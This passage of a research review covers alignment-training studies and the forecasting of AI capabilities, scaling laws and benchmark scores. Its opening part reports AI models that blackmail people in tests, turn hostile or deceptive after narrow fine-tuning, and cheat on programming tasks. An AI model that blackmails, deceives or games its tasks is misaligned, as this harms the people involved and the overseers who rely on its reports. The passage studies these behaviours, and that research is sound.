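The result in the second row surprised the researchers because every example showed an AI resisting a temptation very similar to those in the tests. In the last row's examples, a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, yet this training worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the tests.

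The model trained on advice also did best overall in separate automated audits, while training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in them. A developer who looked only at the original tests would have thought the two methods equally good. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations very different from the tests.

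Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught the reasons for good behaviour. In one step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When they left this step out, misbehaviour rose from about 1 to 19 per cent. But they do not fully understand why several of their methods work, and they say this limits how well they can predict what effect the methods will have in new settings.

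Other attempts to shape a model's character have had mixed results. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about the values they should have, then fine-tuned them identically. The models' values differed depending on the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of a similar method tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason, and did not extend to more realistic tests. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

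Training on insecure code changed behaviour more broadly than anyone intended, and training on examples of good behaviour often changed it less broadly than intended. Knowing exactly what was in the training data did not let the researchers predict which would happen.

### What a surprise is evidence for

A result that surprises some people, given what they know, may still have been predictable, and their expectations change as they learn more. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned a model separately on medical, financial and sports data, and between 27 and 35 per cent of its answers on other subjects were misaligned. This would have astonished most researchers in early 2025, but by October 2026 researchers were producing such models on purpose to study them.

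Published surprises are also a biased sample. Suppose researchers fine-tune 1,000 models and correctly predict the general outcome for 950 of them. If they publish only the other 50, readers will see nothing but failed predictions. The choice of test questions can have a similar effect. Betley and colleagues picked their eight featured questions after seeing that the answers were interesting. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the misalignment rate was 20 per cent on those eight questions but 6 per cent on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

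In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour that it had found while training or testing its models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026). Anthropic published a similar report in October. These reports show that developers still discover some behaviour only by running their models. They don't show how often developers' expectations are wrong, because nobody has counted the cases in which a model behaved as expected.

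A better test would be to record forecasts before an experiment, but few researchers do this. Betley and colleagues did something similar before publishing. They showed other researchers a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. These researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. This is good evidence that the surprise was genuine, but a surprise rating is less informative than a probability, which can be scored against the outcome.

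Some people who had long worried about AI said afterwards that they would have expected something like this, because they believed training would generalise in strange ways. That belief fits almost any odd result, so it would not have helped anyone predict that a model trained to write insecure code would praise Nazis, but not if the users in its training examples had asked for insecure code.

### Whether the explanations predict new results

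An explanation found after a surprise is more convincing if it then predicts something new. The toxic persona explanation has passed some tests of this kind. Wang and colleagues identified the feature using models trained on wrong answers, but it was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on their main test of misalignment, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

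Developers could also use the feature to detect a problem before the usual tests reveal it, although only after training the model. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, the feature became noticeably more active with only 5 per cent incorrect data. Misaligned answers appeared only at higher proportions; 25 per cent was enough for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later found similar features in four open models, as reported in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, sarcasm and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination,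 as we would expect if the persona explanation is right.

Developers do not yet know how to use the persona explanation to prevent misalignment from narrow fine-tuning. If misaligned characters come from a model's original training text, adding more text about well-behaved AIs might be expected to make the model more resistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose original training text portrayed AI differently. All four became misaligned after each of three kinds of narrow fine-tuning, including the one trained on extra examples of good AI behaviour. This result does not refute the persona explanation, because ordinary fiction also contains many human villains.

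Kutasov and colleagues made a more successful prediction. They had concluded that the advice worked by teaching ethical reasoning, so they expected documents about Claude's constitution to help too, even though these looked nothing like the tests. Such documents, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The researchers had predicted the direction of the change but not its size.

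Zhang and colleagues tried to predict how harmless a model's answers to individual questions would be after fine-tuning. Their formula took only the model's internal numbers from before fine-tuning as input, and it accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between questions. But they had to fit the formula to answers from the fine-tuned model first, so someone deciding whether to fine-tune a model could not have used it.

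Evans ended the 2025 talk by asking whether researchers could predict such behaviour in advance instead of discovering it by accident. Researchers can now predict that some kinds of bad data carry a risk, but they can't reliably predict which models the data will affect or how. Domingues and colleagues point out that the proposed explanations lead to competing predictions. However, each explanation is based on a different combination of data, models and training methods, so nobody has been able to test them against each other.

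## Whether new capabilities appear without warning as models grow

The researchers in the previous section could test a model before they fine-tuned it. A company that trains a larger model from scratch has nothing to test until training is under way, so it has to judge what the model will be able to do from the smaller models it has already trained.

Average loss is the easiest thing to forecast in this way. A language model's loss at each point in a text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next. Averaged over a large body of text, the loss falls so steadily as model size, training data and computing power increase that developers fit formulas to it, called scaling laws. In 2022 several researchers argued that specific abilities do not improve as steadily.

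### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives three-digit addition as an example, using published results for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in several sizes in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. The 13-billion-weight version got 8 per cent, and the 175-billion-weight version got 80 per cent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, guessing scores 25 per cent. Every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion weights scored below 30 per cent, and the 280-billion-weight version scored 60 per cent.

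These jumps can happen while the average loss falls smoothly, because each task is a tiny part of all text. Suppose one token in a million belongs to the answer to a sum. If a model's loss on those tokens fell from 5 to 0, its average loss would fall by only 0.000005, too little to see on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues compare the average loss to the average weather of a season, which is easier to forecast than the weather on a single day.

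Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the smaller models' results. They listed dozens of examples, including the two above and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models answer questions truthfully. The smaller versions of Gopher did no better than guessing on TruthfulQA, but the version with 280 billion weights scored more than 20 per cent above chance.

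The Word in Context test shows how misleading smaller models' results can be. The model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when it saw one worked example, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same general design, and the version with 540 billion weights did better than chance. The main difference was that PaLM's training used about eight times as much computation.

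The same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which a version of PaLM with 62 billion weights did better than guessing, although GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion did not. They suggest that PaLM's training data may have been better. A threshold measured on one company's models may therefore be wrong for another's.

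### Four meanings of "emergent"

Researchers use "emergent" in several senses, and an ability can fit one without fitting the others. The term can mean that the score stays flat as models grow and then rises steeply, or that nobody expected the ability at that model size. People also call an ability emergent if nobody trained the model for it, or if the model already had it but nobody noticed until someone found a better prompt.

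An abrupt change can be easy to predict. Water turns to steam abruptly at 100 °C at sea level, for example, and we know this in advance. An ability that improves steadily with model size can still surprise people who never tested for it. Wei and colleagues' definition combines abrupt improvement with unpredictability, and much of the later debate is about whether evidence against one is also evidence against the other.

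### The objection that the jumps come from the scoring

The best-known objection came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the models often improve smoothly and that the researchers' choice of score produces the jump. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer this gives:

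| Probability of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Probability that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

From the top row to the bottom, per-token accuracy rises by about a quarter, while the share of fully correct answers rises more than eightfold. The same improvement looks steady if researchers count wrong tokens, but looks like the sudden appearance of a new ability if they count only fully correct answers.

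Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each token right half the time will produce a perfect ten-token answer about once in 1,000 attempts. On a test of 100 such questions, it has a 91 per cent chance of scoring zero, so it will probably seem unable to do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored. They had GPT-3 and its close relatives multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answers were four or five digits long, the share of perfect answers jumped as model size increased. When the researchers scored the same answers by how many tokens needed changing to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. With many more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

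They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which many of the reported examples came. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores: whether the answer matched the target exactly, and whether the model gave the correct option the highest probability. This figure is meaningful because BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, its jumps disappeared. Some of the other reported jumps may be due to chance, since 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about 10 families of models give some 88,000 combinations in which a jump could appear.

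The researchers also created a jump on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

The paper describes some of the claimed abilities as mirages but explicitly does not rule out emergent abilities in language models. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric.

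### Why a smooth score may not give a forecast

People often need the whole answer to be right. If a model adds 250 and 130 and gets 880, two of the three digits are correct, but the answer is useless. A computer program with one wrong token may not run. Niroula, in a note on the debate, argues that success on most problems worth solving depends non-linearly on the error per token, so a score that makes progress look smooth may not measure what people need.

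Even if this reply is right about the sharp curve, the curve could still be predictable. Suppose the loss per token halves with each tenfold increase in size, and two small models have losses of 0.8 and 0.4. The probability of a perfect ten-token answer is e^(−10 × loss), so these models get 0.03 and 1.8 per cent of answers right. Those two scores alone give little idea of how larger models will score. But if the loss keeps halving, the next two sizes will have losses of 0.2 and 0.1 and get 14 and 37 per cent right, so a forecaster who knew the loss on the task could have predicted the rise.

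In practice, it is difficult to predict when a score will jump. Wei and colleagues had already looked at the loss on the correct answers in 2022, on six BIG-Bench tasks. The loss improved among small models that still scored near chance, but the researchers could not tell from this at what size the score would rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, said in Quanta Magazine (2024) that the 2023 paper doesn't explain how to predict which scores will jump or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

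Some jumps also remain when a continuous score replaces accuracy. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested saved copies of models from different stages of training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar Chinese test. Accuracy began to rise only once the model's average loss on ordinary text fell below a certain value. The Brier score and the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, both continuous, also began to improve only below that value.

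Schaeffer returned to the problem with Schoelkopf and other colleagues in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They used five families of models and twelve multiple-choice tests to trace how a predictable quantity turns into an unpredictable score. The calculation starts with the probability that a model gives the correct answer out of everything it might write. The scoring software then compares this probability with those of the few wrong options in the question, and marks the model right if the correct option has the highest probability.

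Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends partly on how it divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose it gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options and chooses the most probable one. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model is right. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option, it is wrong. A model can therefore get worse at a question even as its probability for the correct answer rises. For example, it would be right with 0.3 on the correct option and the rest spread evenly, but wrong with 0.4 on the correct option and 0.6 on a single wrong one.

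Schaeffer and colleagues measured how different scoring methods weaken the link between training compute and performance on each question in ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For about 90 per cent of the questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with the computing power used in training. That share fell to about 40 per cent when they divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the available options, and it fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong. The Brier score, which had removed LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 paper, did not restore the correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

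Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem, because the shifts between wrong options may not cancel out. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. The researchers found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together, which gives some hope of doing this. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

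### Training the same model hundreds of times

Most of the graphs in this debate show one trained model at each size, so a jump between two sizes could be partly luck. Networks that differ only in their seeds can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs, as an earlier section described. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same variation could produce sudden jumps in ability.

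Researchers trained small transformers to add and to count, with 200 seeds at each model size for addition and 250 for counting. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters. Some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, others had not, and few were in between. As model size increased, performance rose steadily for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others.

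As a simplified example, suppose a successful training run gets 90 per cent of the sums right and a failed run gets none, and the probability of success at five increasing model sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. The average score over many runs rises evenly with size: 9, 27, 45, 63 and 81 per cent. But someone who trains one model at each size will see only scores of 0 or 90 per cent. There is about a 40 per cent chance that both of the smallest models fail and both of the largest succeed (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9), in which case the ability would seem to appear at a particular size.

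The addition results followed this pattern. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly changed gradually. Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change at a much smaller size. Models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared suddenly once the models were deep enough. So the ability did require a minimum size, but most runs failed until the models were well above it.

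Exact matching might have created the two clusters, so the researchers also used a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer. This loss changes smoothly if the individual token losses do. The results still formed two clusters, which counts against the view that switching to a continuous score always turns a jump into a smooth curve.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so for MMLU the researchers started with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies of the version with half a billion weights scored close to zero, because they did not answer in the multiple-choice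 format. At 10 per cent, one group of copies stayed near zero and another scored 25 per cent or more. Above 20 per cent, all 80 copies scored around the level of guessing or better. All copies of the version with 1.5 billion weights reached that level at 10 per cent.

The two groups also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, whereas the loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster. However, guessing would score 25 per cent on MMLU, so much of the "success" in this experiment was learning to reply with one of the available options, which is much simpler than answering the questions.

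If large models behave in the same way, a developer could in principle forecast the probability that a training run will produce an ability. But a company usually trains its largest model only once. If the probability is 50 per cent, nobody can predict the result better than a coin toss without more information about that run. Even if the run is deterministic, knowing its seed helps only if someone can work out what training will produce from it.

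### What changes inside the network

*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), a theoretical paper that briefly discusses the metric objection, argues that no score can settle whether a new ability has appeared. It recommends examining changes in the network's internal representations. It also points out that a network might gain several abilities at about the same time, which would make its average loss look smooth even if each ability appeared suddenly.

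Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, did this with Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds at each size. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. For each seed, they looked for the first saved copy that gave the correct number the highest probability.

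Models trained with different seeds learned the ability at different times, and some of the smallest never learned it. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In the run the researchers show in detail, the probability of the correct number stayed very low for a long time and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

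At the same moment, the model's attention changed. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it uses at each point. To continue 4, 7, 2, 4, 7, a model can find the earlier 7 and copy the number that followed it. This takes at least two heads. One links each number to the one before it, and another uses these links to find the number to copy. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text, and afterwards they showed these two patterns. Each head is of little use for this task without the other, which helps explain why the score rose suddenly.

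Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether the attention patterns caused the improvement. They recorded the patterns in the first copy that could do the task and imposed them on the copy saved just before it, without changing its weights. Replacing the patterns in up to 16 attention heads recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier copy could already do much of the task when given the later copy's attention patterns. Results were similar for two other kinds of task, completing a pattern and working out which person a sentence refers to.

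They also trained models on an artificial task where they knew the correct attention pattern. The input was 16 random bits, and each output bit depended on whether the number of 1s among three particular input bits was odd or even. Two of the three bits are no help in predicting the answer, so a model gains nothing until it finds all three. The overall loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped each time the model found another set of three. When the researchers pushed the model's attention towards the correct bits from the start, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

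Havlík, the philosopher who compared networks to the weather, thinks that abilities are properties of a whole network and that predicting when one will appear is practically impossible. The Pythia results partly contradict this view, because researchers could trace simple abilities to a few heads. But they chose those heads by comparing copies of the model from before and after the jump, so the method works only after an ability has appeared.

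Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used a similar mechanism to make forecasts. Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings but different seeds, and recorded when each formed the attention head that links each token to the one before it. The models learned to continue repeated sequences in almost the same order as they formed this head (a rank correlation of 0.977). This typically gave 975 steps of warning, or about 15 per cent of training. In all 15 models that Howe had set aside, the ability appeared within the predicted 300-step range.

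The same warning failed in an artificial language where linking each token to the previous one was useful for another reason. It gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which Howe made the ability impossible to learn. A rule that also included other parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. A forecaster therefore has to know quite precisely how an ability works. Howe limits the claim to small models and abilities whose mechanism researchers already understand.

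All three studies used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and in the MMLU experiment Zhao and colleagues re-randomised only the top of pretrained models. Simple abilities became more reliable as the models grew, so a leading model will probably acquire them whatever its seed. Harder abilities that the largest models can only just learn might depend on the seed.

### Abilities nobody trained for or looked for

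Developers choose a model's training method and data, but they do not choose most of its abilities one by one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. GPT-3's original training rewarded it only for predicting the next token, and it learned to add because some of the text contained sums. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, considers this notable in its own right. The metric objection does not apply to this observation, which does not depend on how the results are scored.

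An ability that nobody trained for can also go unnoticed because nobody has a reason to test for it. Ganguli and colleagues tried using language models as recommendation systems, an unusual use for them, and found that larger models did better. In another of their examples, the makers of the game AI Dungeon had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but the model kept its general abilities, and players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic.

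Better prompts have revealed abilities in models that seemed to lack them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped once people prompted models to work step by step. Scores from the older prompts would have been a poor forecast of what the same models could do. In the results that Wei and colleagues collected, however, step-by-step prompting did better than ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion weights. Researchers who tried it on small models could have concluded that it was useless.

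A late discovery of this kind is not caused by a change in the model. The developers could have found the ability earlier with the better prompt, but they did not know to try it. A failed test therefore shows only that the model failed with the prompts the testers used.

Such failures can also mislead people about the next model. If a poor prompt hides an ability in every small model, the scores will stay flat, and people may expect larger models to lack it too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends that before calling an ability emergent, researchers use a continuous score where they can, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, and look for internal changes that come before the visible jump. These checks can expose a false jump, and the internal changes might give some warning of a real one. The checks are harder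 to apply to an ability nobody has thought of testing.

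## What can be forecast about trained systems, and how well

According to the argument from determinism, a trained system's behaviour on new inputs is predictable. This claim is easiest to defend when it is about statistics, because people can often forecast averages and rates even when they cannot forecast individual answers. Someone can forecast that a model will get 60 per cent of a set of science questions right without having a copy of the model or a theory of how it works. The forecast relies only on a pattern in earlier results continuing to hold. It has to be tested on results the forecaster had not seen, because a flexible enough formula will fit any results already known.

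### Average loss

Researchers forecast average loss, also called log-perplexity, better than any other quantity. A lower loss means the model predicts the next token better. At a loss of 0.91, the typical probability the model gives the right token is about 40 per cent (e^−0.91).

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with up to about 16 billion weights and fitted this formula:

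L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large both became. For Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. For a model with a quarter of the weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about the same computing power to train, it gives 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937. The researchers trained this smaller model, called Chinchilla, and it did better than Gopher, as their analysis had predicted.

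The formula's constants are less certain than its ranking of models. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published graphs and found that the formula did not fit them well. Their fit puts the floor on loss at 1.82 instead of 1.69. It still ranks Chinchilla ahead of Gopher, with predicted losses of 1.97 and 2.00, but the two formulas' predictions differ more and more for models far larger than these.

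OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast made shortly after GPT-4's training began. OpenAI fitted a curve to smaller models that had used the same training method and at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. Such a curve, called a scaling law, describes what happens when a developer enlarges a model without changing the training method, so a new method can require new constants.

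### A break in the trend

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out set of OpenAI's code. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

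Anyone who had extended the old line would have predicted a fall of about 0.017 over the nine months after the break, but at the new rate the fall was 0.117. The difference is as much as the old trend would have covered in four and a half years. A margin of error based on the earlier scatter would not have helped, because it assumes that whatever produced the old trend will continue.

Data from before a break in a trend do not show that the break is coming, and for some time afterwards there are few new data to fit. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimates of the speed-up range from about four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. If the loss was previously falling by 0.022 a year, it could fall by 0.09 to 0.22 over the next year, even if the new trend continues.

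The break does not refute scaling laws, because OpenAI's graph plots loss against date, while a scaling law relates loss to size, data or computing power. A company can depart from its past trend over time by spending more or improving its methods. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research progress at once. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but regards it as the explanation that any alternative must improve on.

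Part of the break may also come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reports a concern that the figures may not allow for a change after GPT-4 in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. If the newer models split the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. This could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later fall look sharper. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact. The blogger doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small.

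### What the loss leaves out

Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, we would not know what a model can do. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss on OpenAI's graph, although they are nearly three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable because OpenAI had improved the later stages of training and taught its models to reason at length. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan still considers the loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

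Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a forecast of the loss would miss. Among open reasoning models whose base models have the same loss, scores on a general index of capabilities still rise over time, at 52 per cent of the rate for the best open models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading closed models.

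A break in one trend is weak evidence of a break in another. The break of early 2026 does not appear in two general indexes of capabilities, according to Techkoll. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output to work on a problem, and that this ability improved at different times from the loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of its four measures, but around the arrival of reasoning models, when the loss was barely changing. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, a test that allows only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools.

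Pachocki has linked particular losses to abilities. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the 2026 rate and more than three years at the earlier rate. OpenAI does not specify the capabilities it expects, so its forecast will be hard to score. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as remarking that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

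### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions. Forecasting a benchmark score directly avoids the step from loss to ability. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score a developer can reach with a given budget of computing power. They used results from about 5,000 models on a public leaderboard and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. For each of six benchmarks they fitted a curve of this form:

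q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

Here z is the logarithm of the computing power used in pretraining, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The curve starts flat, rises, then levels off. The researchers placed it so that 98 per cent of finished models score on or below it, so it describes what the best models achieve with a given amount of computing power. With 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the attainable scores are 83 per cent on a test of following instructions, 54 per cent on hard competition mathematics and 42 per cent on graduate-level science questions.

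The curves were fitted to models from one period and tested on models from the next three months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models on or below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, and to a lesser extent in instruction following, too many new models scored above the curve.

The 2-point error does not by itself show that the curves are useful forecasts. A curve drawn at 100 per cent for every budget would be useless, but its error would also be 2 points because all the models would fall on or below it. The researchers used another measure that also penalises curves for being too high. By this measure, averaged over all six benchmarks, the error on new models was about a fifth lower than that of a flat line that ignored computing power. The researchers tested the curves only on budgets that earlier models had covered. The results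 therefore support near-term forecasts for models of a familiar size, but do not show that the method can predict the scores of a much larger model.

The curves can also move a long way over several years. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable mathematics score for a model with 13 billion weights rose from 3 per cent at the start of their data to 94 per cent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, it rose from 15 to 52 per cent, even though this was one of the four benchmarks that had looked stable from one period to the next. A forecast of a small model's abilities in 2026 based on an early curve would have been far too low on both.

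Other attempts to extrapolate benchmark scores have a poor record. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results and found that scores closely followed a simple scaling trend in only 39 per cent of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. One reason scores are hard to extrapolate is that they depend on how a model divides its probability among the wrong answers, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed in the dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly.

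### Reading a model's progress from expert solutions

If a model fails every question on a hard test, its score gives a forecaster almost nothing to extrapolate from. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) get more information from such a model by measuring how well it predicts each token of a correct solution written by an expert, either a person or a stronger model. A model that cannot yet solve the problem may still give a high probability to the crucial step once it has read the steps before it.

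The researchers calculate ten quantities for each token, such as the rank the model gave to the expert's choice. They average each quantity in eight ways, for example by counting rare tokens more heavily. A formula combines the 80 resulting numbers to forecast how models will rank on a test. The researchers tried the formula on 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights and six hard benchmarks, fitting it to four benchmarks at a time and testing it on the other two.

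The forecast rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the real ones, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss on ordinary web text. With 18 models, a correlation of 0.81 means that a model's forecast rank is typically off by about three places, compared with about six for a correlation of 0.36 and about seven for random guessing. The test was a stricter check of whether the formula works on other benchmarks than of whether it works on other models, because 60 per cent of the models had also been used to fit it.

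This method can also forecast scores during training. Patel and colleagues report that its error was about half that of existing methods when extrapolating over an 18-fold increase in computing power. But someone must first know which task matters and have solutions to it.

### Accuracy when the data change

In the forecasts so far, the test questions stay the same while the models change. Developers also need to forecast how an existing model will perform on data unlike its training data. Image classifiers show a surprising regularity that could help with this even when nobody knows how the model generalises. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that did best on the original images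 generally still did best on the new ones.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similar patterns in satellite images, wildlife photographs and several other collections. If we plot each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on unfamiliar data, the points lie close to a straight line, once we have rescaled both axes:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on old data) + b

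The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where a gain of one percentage point is harder to achieve. Suppose two classifiers score 80 and 90 per cent on old pictures, and 60 and 75 per cent on new ones. On the stretched scale, the line through these two points has a slope of about 0.96. For a third classifier that scores 95 per cent on the old pictures, the forecast is about 85 per cent on the new ones. The linear relationship held for classifiers with different designs, training times and amounts of data, so a forecaster often does not need to know what features a classifier uses.

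Usually someone has to label some new pictures to find the line, but in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to estimate it without those labels. They measured how often pairs of networks give the same label, whether or not it is correct. Where accuracy follows a line, this rate of agreement follows a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. A hospital could therefore run several networks on its own unlabelled scans to estimate how accurate a network will be on them.

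Tissue slides are one of the exceptions. Miller and colleagues found much weaker correlations on the tumour data described earlier and on some artificially corrupted pictures. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports cases where the models that did better on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data. This can happen if a feature such as the background helps with familiar pictures but causes errors on others. Someone who chose the model with the best ordinary test score would then get one of the worst for actual use. Developers still need some labelled examples to check whether a given change of data is one of the exceptions, because measuring agreement does not settle this.

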